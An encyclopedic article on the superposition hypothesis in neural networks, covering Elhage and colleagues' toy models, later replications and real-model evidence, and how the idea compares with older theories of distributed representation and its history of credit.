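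At p = 0.1, the kurtosis is 10. Suppose a feature needs an importance of 1 to receive a full dimension. Under the formula Scherlis and colleagues derived, a feature with importance 0.5 then receives about 0.36 of a dimension, and one with importance below about 0.22 receives none. As features become rarer, they share dimensions over a wider range of importances.

The theory identifies the best solution for this particular network, but training may not always reach it. The theory also suggests that the regular shapes depend on the network's design. When a layer uses its full capacity, the features divide into blocks that do not interfere with one another. The ReLU networks formed many small blocks, such as pairs and triangles, whereas the squaring network formed one large block with less internal order.

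### Can a network compute with superposed features?

Storing features is useful only if later layers can use them. To study this, Elhage and colleagues needed neurons with an activation function in the hidden layer, which also gives that layer a privileged basis. They first added a ReLU to the hidden layer of the original model, which had ten features and five neurons. When features were active at least half the time, each neuron represented one feature. When they were active 4 per cent of the time or less, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. But the task did not need the hidden ReLU, and training produced networks that bypassed it whenever possible.

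The researchers therefore chose a task that does need it, which was to output the absolute value of every feature. Active features now ranged from −1 to 1. A network can compute an absolute value exactly with two neurons:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A small network with three features and six neurons learned this method, which uses two neurons per feature. At that rate, 40 neurons would be enough for 20 features, but Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons on 100 features, each 0.8 times as important as the one before.

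| Probability that a feature is active | Neurons in the trained network |
|---|---|
| 1 to 0.3 | All respond to one feature |
| 0.1 | A few are slightly polysemantic |
| 0.03 | A small number are highly polysemantic |
| 0.001 | All are highly polysemantic |

The networks were thus approximating a nonlinear calculation for more features than their neurons could handle separately. At intermediate levels of sparsity, the neurons for the most important features were usually pure, while others in the same layer were polysemantic. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. These neurons would look pure if judged only by their strongest activations, a problem that had also affected the tests of SoLU models.

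In one network, the researchers worked out how two features shared neurons. One neuron receives the first feature with a weight of 2 and the second with a weight of −½, and its weights to the first and second outputs are ½ and 2. If the first feature is 1 and the second is 0, the neuron's activation is 2, which correctly adds 1 to the first output but wrongly adds 4 to the second. If the first feature is 0 and the second is −1, the activation is ½, which correctly adds 1 to the second output and wrongly adds only ¼ to the first. Almost all the interference therefore falls on the second feature. Another neuron strongly inhibits the second output whenever the first feature would disturb it, and the final ReLU sets the negative result to zero.

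This is good evidence that some computation is possible in superposition, but the task is an easy test because each output depends on only one feature. Elhage and colleagues left open whether the task was typical. They also could not use the loss to measure how much computation superposition had added, because changing the sparsity changes the task.

Later theory suggests that computing features is harder than storing them. Shi and colleagues report a 2024 result by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit about networks that compute many yes-or-no features from other yes-or-no features. The number of dimensions needed to store sparse features grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. But under the theorem's conditions, a layer of m neurons can compute at most on the order of m²/log m new features, which is still more than the number of neurons but far fewer than the layer could store.

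### Replications

Several researchers outside the original team repeated the experiments before publication, writing their own code from a draft of the paper. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reproduced the basic results, the phase changes, and the experiment with 400 features. McGrath reproduced the basic results and the phase changes. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced the basic results, the clustering at certain fractions, and the sudden jumps between arrangements during training. They found these surprisingly easy to replicate.

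Sachan also found that the phase diagrams looked quite different with other activation functions. The finding that superposition occurs was therefore more robust than the findings about exactly when it occurs.

In further replications after publication, Spencer Becker-Kahn reproduced some of the main graphs, and Marius Hobbhahn obtained the same findings for the basic results and for networks with a ReLU in the hidden layer. Adam Jermyn and Evan Hubinger then worked with Nicholas Schiefer, one of the original researchers, to look for ways to prevent polysemantic neurons. By using enough neurons and a suitable starting point for training, they produced toy models in which each neuron responded to one feature. In at least some cases, this did not seem to make the models worse.

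Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested whether a sparse autoencoder could recover known features. They trained it on data generated from sparse combinations of directions they had chosen, and it found almost identical directions. Their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive, possibly because the autoencoders were too small or had not trained for long enough.

All this makes it very unlikely that the original results came from a programming error. But the replications used the same kind of artificial data, so they add little to what is known about real networks.

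### From toy models to real networks

Elhage and colleagues went beyond earlier proposals by clearly demonstrating superposition in trained networks whose features were known, and by explaining when it occurs. As far as they knew, nobody had unambiguously demonstrated superposition of features in a neural network before. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which describes features found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, credits the toy models with prompting efforts to decode superposition by dictionary learning.

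Elhage and colleagues claimed much less about real networks than about their toy models. They thought that superposition, and the mixture of pure and polysemantic neurons, would probably carry over. They were much less sure about the regular shapes and the jumps during training, and suspected that the shapes were at least partly specific to the toy model. Their open questions included how realistic the models were and whether a statistical test could detect superposition.

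"Toy Models of Superposition" argues that its results are relevant to real networks mainly because they agree with what researchers had already seen. In InceptionV1, for example, later layers have more polysemantic neurons. Those layers also detect more specific features, which should be rarer, and the toy models predict more superposition for rarer features. This agreement is weaker evidence than a successful new prediction, because the researchers knew about polysemantic neurons when they designed the models. Polysemantic neurons may also have another cause. According to Shi and colleagues, a 2024 study by Victor Lecomte and others found that random starting weights can leave several features on one neuron even when the layer has enough room for all of them.

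The toy models also suggest a limit on how many features a real layer could hold. A high-dimensional space has many nearly orthogonal directions, but if each feature is active with a fixed probability, adding features also increases the number active at once. Elhage and colleagues used results from compressed sensing to estimate that the number of recoverable features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. A layer can hold more features per dimension when the features are sparser.

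By 2026, the evidence from real models was more extensive but still indirect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact", though it notes that many features extracted from these models have a much clearer meaning than individual neurons and that some affect the models' behaviour. But Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which sparse autoencoders did nearly as well on several standard tests when their directions had barely moved from random starting positions. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the directions are the model's own. The geometry also differs from that of the toy models. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), language models arrange features such as the months of the year in circles and place related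 features close together. The paper reproduces both patterns in small networks trained on correlated features, where interference can help reconstruction rather than only add noise.

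## Is the hypothesis the old idea of distributed representation under a new name?

The coloured shapes used earlier to compare local and distributed codes come from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, who described four codes for them in 1989. His local code has 16 on-off units, his semi-local code eight, and his highly distributed code four. In his semi-distributed code, each unit helps represent several colours or several shapes.

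Thorpe's names suggest a single scale from local to distributed codes. In 2023, Olah argued that these codes differ in two separate ways. One is composition, which means representing an object as a combination of independent features, such as its colour and shape. The other is superposition, which means representing more features than there are units.

| Thorpe's name | What each unit responds to | Composition? | Superposition? |
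|---|---|---|---|
| Local | One combination of colour and shape | No | No |
| Semi-local | One colour or one shape | Yes | No |
| Semi-distributed | Several colours or several shapes | Yes | Yes |
| Highly distributed | Many different combinations | No | Yes |

A later unit can detect whether an object is red by adding up the local code's four units for red objects. Olah still did not think this code has a feature for red. Other sums could pick out any other set of objects just as well, so being able to read a property from a layer does not show that the layer has a feature for it.

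The highly distributed code has the same features as the local code, which are 16 unrelated combinations rather than separate colours and shapes. It cannot represent anything between these combinations, such as a purple square with rounded corners.

However, four units can also keep colour and shape apart. Suppose two units encode the colours in binary, from 00 to 11, and the other two encode the shapes the same way. A later unit can then detect colour 11 by adding the first two activations and applying a threshold of 1.5, and similar sums detect the other colours. The number of units therefore does not show which kind of code a layer uses.

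### Why composition and superposition compete

Olah's argument is about how a layer uses its patterns. A layer of m on-off units has 2^m possible patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2^n patterns, so the layer has room for only m features. If the features never occur together, each needs one pattern, and the layer has room for almost 2^m of them.

Between these extremes, the limit depends on how many features can be active at once. The table shows the number of patterns for a layer of 20 units, with one pattern reserved for "nothing present".

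| Features active at once | Most features the layer could represent |
|---|---|
| Any number | 20 |
| Up to 5 | 42 |
| Up to 3 | 184 |
| Up to 2 | 1,447 |
| Up to 1 | 1,048,575 |

These are upper limits, and the actual numbers may be lower if later units have to read the features with weighted sums. But they show why Olah thought the two strategies compete and why a network can mix them. When features rarely combine, many patterns are left free to represent more features.

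Thorpe's semi-distributed code is a mixture of this kind. In Olah's description, units A and B together mean "green", and units D and E together mean "square". Suppose that units A, B and C represent green as 110, red as 101, blue as 011 and yellow as 111, and that three more units represent four shapes in the same way, so that six units represent eight features. A later unit can detect green by adding A and B, subtracting C and applying a threshold of 1.5.

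This code is always correct when only one object is present. When a green square and a red square are present together, all three colour units are active and the layer represents a yellow square. The semi-local code would correctly represent green, red and square.

Researchers often credit distributed representations with both generalising well and representing more things than there are neurons. Olah concluded that these advantages trade off against each other, because the first comes from composition and the second from superposition. He did not claim that this was new, said he did not know the work on neural coding and connectionism comprehensively, and asked readers for earlier references.

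In 1988, Rosenfeld and Touretzky gave capacity formulas that describe much of the same trade-off for symbols with arbitrary patterns, but they did not separate composition from superposition.

### What "distributed" has meant

Comparing the old and new ideas is difficult partly because "distributed" has never had a single meaning. Feldman complained about this in 1986. *Distributed vs. local representation* questions whether it helps to define distribution by which units correspond to which items, and considers properties that might be more basic. *Local versus distributed* (2005), a commentary on a defence of local codes in psychology, calls the two terms "open to misinterpretation" and a poor description of how neurons represent things.

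Elhage and colleagues ran into the same problem in 2022. They pointed out that Thorpe's code becomes "more distributed" whether it goes from 16 units to eight or from 16 to four, but in different senses. The eight-unit code represents independent features separately, while the four-unit code represents more items than it has neurons. They thought that some influential deep learning work had used the first sense and other work the second. Olah's 2023 note expanded on this distinction and called the first sense "composition".

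The superposition hypothesis is not the same as the claim that networks use distributed representations, because superposition and distributed coding can each occur without the other. When two orthogonal features share two neurons, the code is distributed but the features are not in superposition. The smallest of the 2022 toy models superposes two features on a single unit, so its code is not distributed by the 1986 definition of Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart. In large layers, the two usually occur together.

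### How the precursors compare

It is fairer to ask whether any particular older idea already contained the hypothesis, and the table compares the main candidates. Its last column covers citations and acknowledgements in the 2020 essay that named superposition and in the 2022 paper on toy models, including the paper's later revisions.

| Idea | What it superposes | Main limit | Does sparsity matter? | Can the parts be recovered? | Documented link |
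|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associative net (1969) | Pairs of patterns, in on-off switches | Too many switches turned on | Yes, patterns must be very sparse for efficiency | Yes, until the network is overloaded | None found |
| Matrix memory (1972) | Associations, in graded weights | Similar keys | It helps, because sparse keys are nearly orthogonal | One datum at a time, with crosstalk | None found |
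| Coarse coding (1986) | Items that activate overlapping sets of units | Similar items present together | Yes | Yes, if few similar items are present | Only to distributed codes in general, through Thorpe |
| Symbol memory (1988) | The patterns of stored symbols | Number of symbols held at once | Yes | Yes, with a small risk of ghosts | None found |
| Vector symbolic architectures (1990s onwards) | Long vectors for symbols | Noise from the other vectors | The vectors can be dense, but the sum can hold only so many | Approximately, using a list of known vectors | Added after readers mentioned it |
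| Word senses (2016) | Vectors for a word's senses | Rare senses are hard to detect | Yes, with at most five atoms per word | Approximately, by sparse coding | Added after publication |
| Many models in one network (2019) | Whole models, in weights | Noise from the other models | No, but the network uses one model at a time | Yes, with the right context | Cited from the start |
| Superposition hypothesis (2020 and 2022) | Feature directions | Features active together | Yes | Approximately, with a nonlinearity | |

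Sparsity matters in most rows, but different things are sparse. In the associative net, few lines are active. In the symbol memory, each pattern can use many units, but the memory holds few symbols. The superposition hypothesis requires only that few features are active, even if many neurons are. Elhage and colleagues noted that their use of sparse coding reverses the usual one in neuroscience, where researchers often suppose that neurons form a sparse code for their inputs. Interpretability researchers instead look for a sparse code hidden in the activity of neurons.

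The work on word senses is the closest match to the hypothesis, because it involves learned vectors and more directions than dimensions. The symbol memory is mathematically close to the hypothesis, but its designers chose the patterns.

### Was the work on word vectors the first?

"Toy Models of Superposition" now describes the 2016 work by Arora and colleagues as the "earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that we're aware of". The original version, from September 2022, did not include that sentence. In it, Elhage and colleagues wrote that they knew of two separate origins of the idea: the attempt to explain polysemantic neurons, and the work by Cheung and colleagues on storing many models in one set of weights. Their reference list did not include Arora and colleagues.

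In the revised version, Elhage and colleagues put the word-vector work first and described Goh's extension of it to other kinds of network. They also thanked Trenton Bricken and Manjari Narayan for pointing out valuable related work they had missed, but did not say which work each had suggested.

Taken literally, the new sentence dates superposition decades too late. In 1972, Kohonen described a second pattern as "superimposed" on the traces of the first. The superposition catastrophe got its name in the 1980s, and van Gelder defined distributed representation by superposition in 1991. *Distributed vs. local representation* mentions both older senses. It gives an example of one pattern representing several items and notes that feedforward connectionist networks routinely use one set of weights for many associations.

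The sentence is easier to defend if "superposition" means that learned vectors contain more feature directions than dimensions. Arora and colleagues reported such vectors four years before "Zoom In", although they used "superposition" only for the sum of a word's senses. GloVe, one of the algorithms they studied, is also only loosely a neural network.

Their method had precedents too. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier attempts to extract meaningful codes from word vectors, starting with a 1989 study by Helge Ritter and Kohonen, who had built the matrix memory. Researchers tested several of these codes by asking people to pick the word that did not belong in a group. With the sparse vectors that Murphy and colleagues made in 2012, people chose correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for ordinary compressed vectors.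 When Faruqui and colleagues applied sparse coding to existing word vectors in 2015, accuracy rose from 57 to 71 per cent.

These studies showed that sparse codes were easier to interpret. Arora and colleagues added the claim that the original vector is a sum of separate meanings, so their paper is a reasonable starting point for superposition of features, though only in this sense. Elhage and colleagues also limited the statement to what they knew.

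### Evidence of influence

The 2020 essay by Olah and colleagues contains little evidence that they drew on older theories of distributed representation. They cited 44 works, including a 2013 paper on word vectors by Mikolov and colleagues and a 1962 study of cells in the cat's visual cortex. They did not cite Arora and colleagues, Thorpe or the 1986 chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart. They explained why superposition is possible by appealing to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

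Olah and his coauthors had discussed their work with neuroscientists. Olah had presented the essay's ideas informally at the Redwood Center for Neuroscience, and in the acknowledgements they thank Nick Barry and Sophia Sanborn for engaging deeply with possible connections to neuroscience. The advice they describe in detail was about method. In 2019, for example, Brian Wandell urged them to study families of neurons and not to rely on tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response against a property such as orientation. The acknowledgements don't connect any of these conversations with superposition.

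The essay's acknowledgments also include Bruno Olshausen, who is linked to more of these lines of work than anyone else. He and Field proposed sparse coding in the 1990s, and in 2019 he co-authored both the many-models paper and a study of atoms in word vectors. He could easily have passed on the idea or the word, but he is thanked only in general terms.

Gabriel Goh is the most direct link. In 2016 he credited Arora and colleagues and wrote about "sparse superposition" in the vectors inside deeper networks. In 2020 he co-wrote the essay that named superposition in vision models. According to the essay, Goh discovered the first circuit motif, in which negative weights make a neuron more specialised, and worked out the mechanisms behind several neurons. The essay does not record who chose the name "superposition".

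A shared author makes influence plausible, but the evidence does not establish it. The essay does not cite Goh's post, and the original version of the 2022 paper left out Arora and colleagues even though Goh gave detailed feedback on the paper. That version did cite a different paper by Goh, about features in linear models. In their revised history, Elhage and colleagues describe the study of polysemantic neurons as running "in parallel" with the work on word vectors, which suggests that they did not think one came directly from the other.

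By 2022, the links to older work were more explicit. "Toy Models of Superposition" cites Thorpe for the coloured shapes, Olshausen and Field for sparse coding, and a 2003 article by Tony Plate for the binding problem. It does not cite the 1986 chapter, but it does cite later work on linear networks co-written by McClelland, one of the chapter's three authors. Elhage and colleagues used that work to explain why their linear model never superposes features.

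At least one older argument carried over openly. Feldman and others had argued that the brain has too few neurons to give every person or concept its own "grandmother neuron". Elhage and colleagues noted that this argument was common in neuroscience and thought it even stronger for language models, which presumably represent more people than they have neurons.

### The case for continuity

Elhage and colleagues learned of other connections only after publication. They added a short list of these to the revised paper and warned that they did not understand the listed work well enough to review it in detail.

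The first was vector symbolic architectures, the family that includes Plate's and Kanerva's binding methods. A reader made the same connection in *alternative models of superposition*, an online discussion, and noted a mathematical similarity between recent associative memories and the attention layers of transformers. In a 2021 review, Kleyko, Davies and colleagues, including Olshausen and Kanerva, call "computing in superposition" the distinguishing feature of these architectures. A year later, Elhage and colleagues similarly described their absolute-value networks as performing computation in superposition. In the older models, though, a designer specifies the operations, while the toy networks learned theirs.

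The second connection was to frames. A frame, like a basis, is a set of vectors that can describe every point in a space, but it may contain more vectors than the space has dimensions. Three vectors at 120 degrees to one another in a plane form the Mercedes-Benz frame, and the toy models sometimes arranged features in the same triangle. Frame theory guarantees that the activation vector can be rebuilt from the three readouts by multiplying each direction by its readout, adding the results and taking two thirds of the total. It doesn't guarantee that the readouts reveal the features' strengths, which interpretability researchers need, so they also have to assume sparsity.

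Klindt and colleagues go further and treat superposition as a single principle that runs from van Gelder and Smolensky in 1990 through Arora and colleagues to the toy models. They take their formal definition from Smolensky. A network uses superposition if its representation of several things together is the sum of its representations of each:

Ψ(A and B) = Ψ(A) + Ψ(B)

They tested this on a vision transformer with generated images of an elephant, a pink ball, and the two together. The activation vectors for the first two images added up to roughly the vector for the third. Over ten such examples, the similarity between the sum and the combined image was significantly above a baseline for the activations but not for the raw pixels.

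This is evidence for continuity with the superposition of patterns, but it does not test superposition of features, because a layer with 1,000 orthogonal features in 1,000 dimensions would satisfy the equation perfectly. To get superposition of features, Klindt and colleagues also assume that the world contains more features than the network has dimensions.

Bricken's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, connects the old and new work through sparsity instead. The first part argues that attention in transformers approximates Kanerva's Sparse Distributed Memory, and describes the memory's neurons as storing "a superposition of multiple patterns". The second part uses the same memory to reduce catastrophic forgetting, and the last uses dictionary learning to find features in a language model. Bricken was also one of the two readers who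 sent Elhage and colleagues work they had missed. One person's research therefore connects old memory models to interpretability, but this connection dates from after the hypothesis was named, so it cannot explain where the name came from.

Another example shows how broad the similarity is. When Bricken and his co-authors added noise to a network's inputs during training, the neurons' biases became more negative and most neurons stayed off most of the time. The toy models also learned negative biases, which removed interference between features. Negative biases blocked unwanted signals in both cases, but they produced a layer of sparsely active neurons in the first and more accurate recovery of sparse features from a smaller layer in the second.

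### The case for a new claim

Three parts of the 2022 work have the best claim to be new, and each has a partial precedent.

The first is that the networks learned to superpose features. The designers of the associative net, the word-set units and the symbol memory chose overlapping codes themselves and calculated how well they would work. Later connectionists did study codes that networks had learned, but O'Reilly and Busby, for instance, counted whole scenes rather than features. Elhage and colleagues had chosen the features, so they could check that training had fitted more features into a layer than the layer had dimensions. This is the strongest argument against calling the hypothesis an old idea renamed, because no capacity calculation could have shown that networks learn to superpose features.

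The second is the role of co-occurrence, which Elhage and colleagues named as the notable difference between their work and the neuroscience they had encountered. They argued that a network can tolerate extreme superposition if it only ever represents one item at a time. A brain area that plans a reach towards one of several distant targets does this. But neurons that represent fine and coarse detail in an image have to represent several items at once when the image is visual noise, which contains detail at every scale.

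This may be right for neuroscience, but connectionists had already made the number of items present central to their calculations. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart matched the width of receptive fields to the spacing of the items present, and Rosenfeld and Touretzky's formula has the number of symbols held at once in its exponent. Elhage and colleagues added a map of how whether a network ignores a feature or overlaps it with others depends on the probability that the feature is present.

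The third is the use of a nonlinearity to filter out interference, which is the weakest claim to novelty because the associative net already used a threshold for the same purpose. The newer result is that training never produced superposition without the ReLU, but did produce it on sparse data with the ReLU.

The two ideas also differ in purpose. Connectionists asked how a brain or a machine could store a great deal in few units, and coarse coding was one answer. Olah and colleagues started from neurons that responded to both cats and cars and asked why such neurons existed. Superposition was their explanation, and it could be false even if such a code would work well.

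Elhage and colleagues also suggested what their results could mean for neuroscience. They noted that the brain's need to save energy may favour codes in which few neurons fire, which would give individual neurons a special role, as an activation function does in an artificial network. Some neuroscientists had proposed that brain areas compute with sparse codes and compress them only to send signals along a limited number of nerve fibres. The absolute-value networks computed with features that were still partly compressed, so Elhage and colleagues thought that a receiving area might not need to unpack the signals completely.
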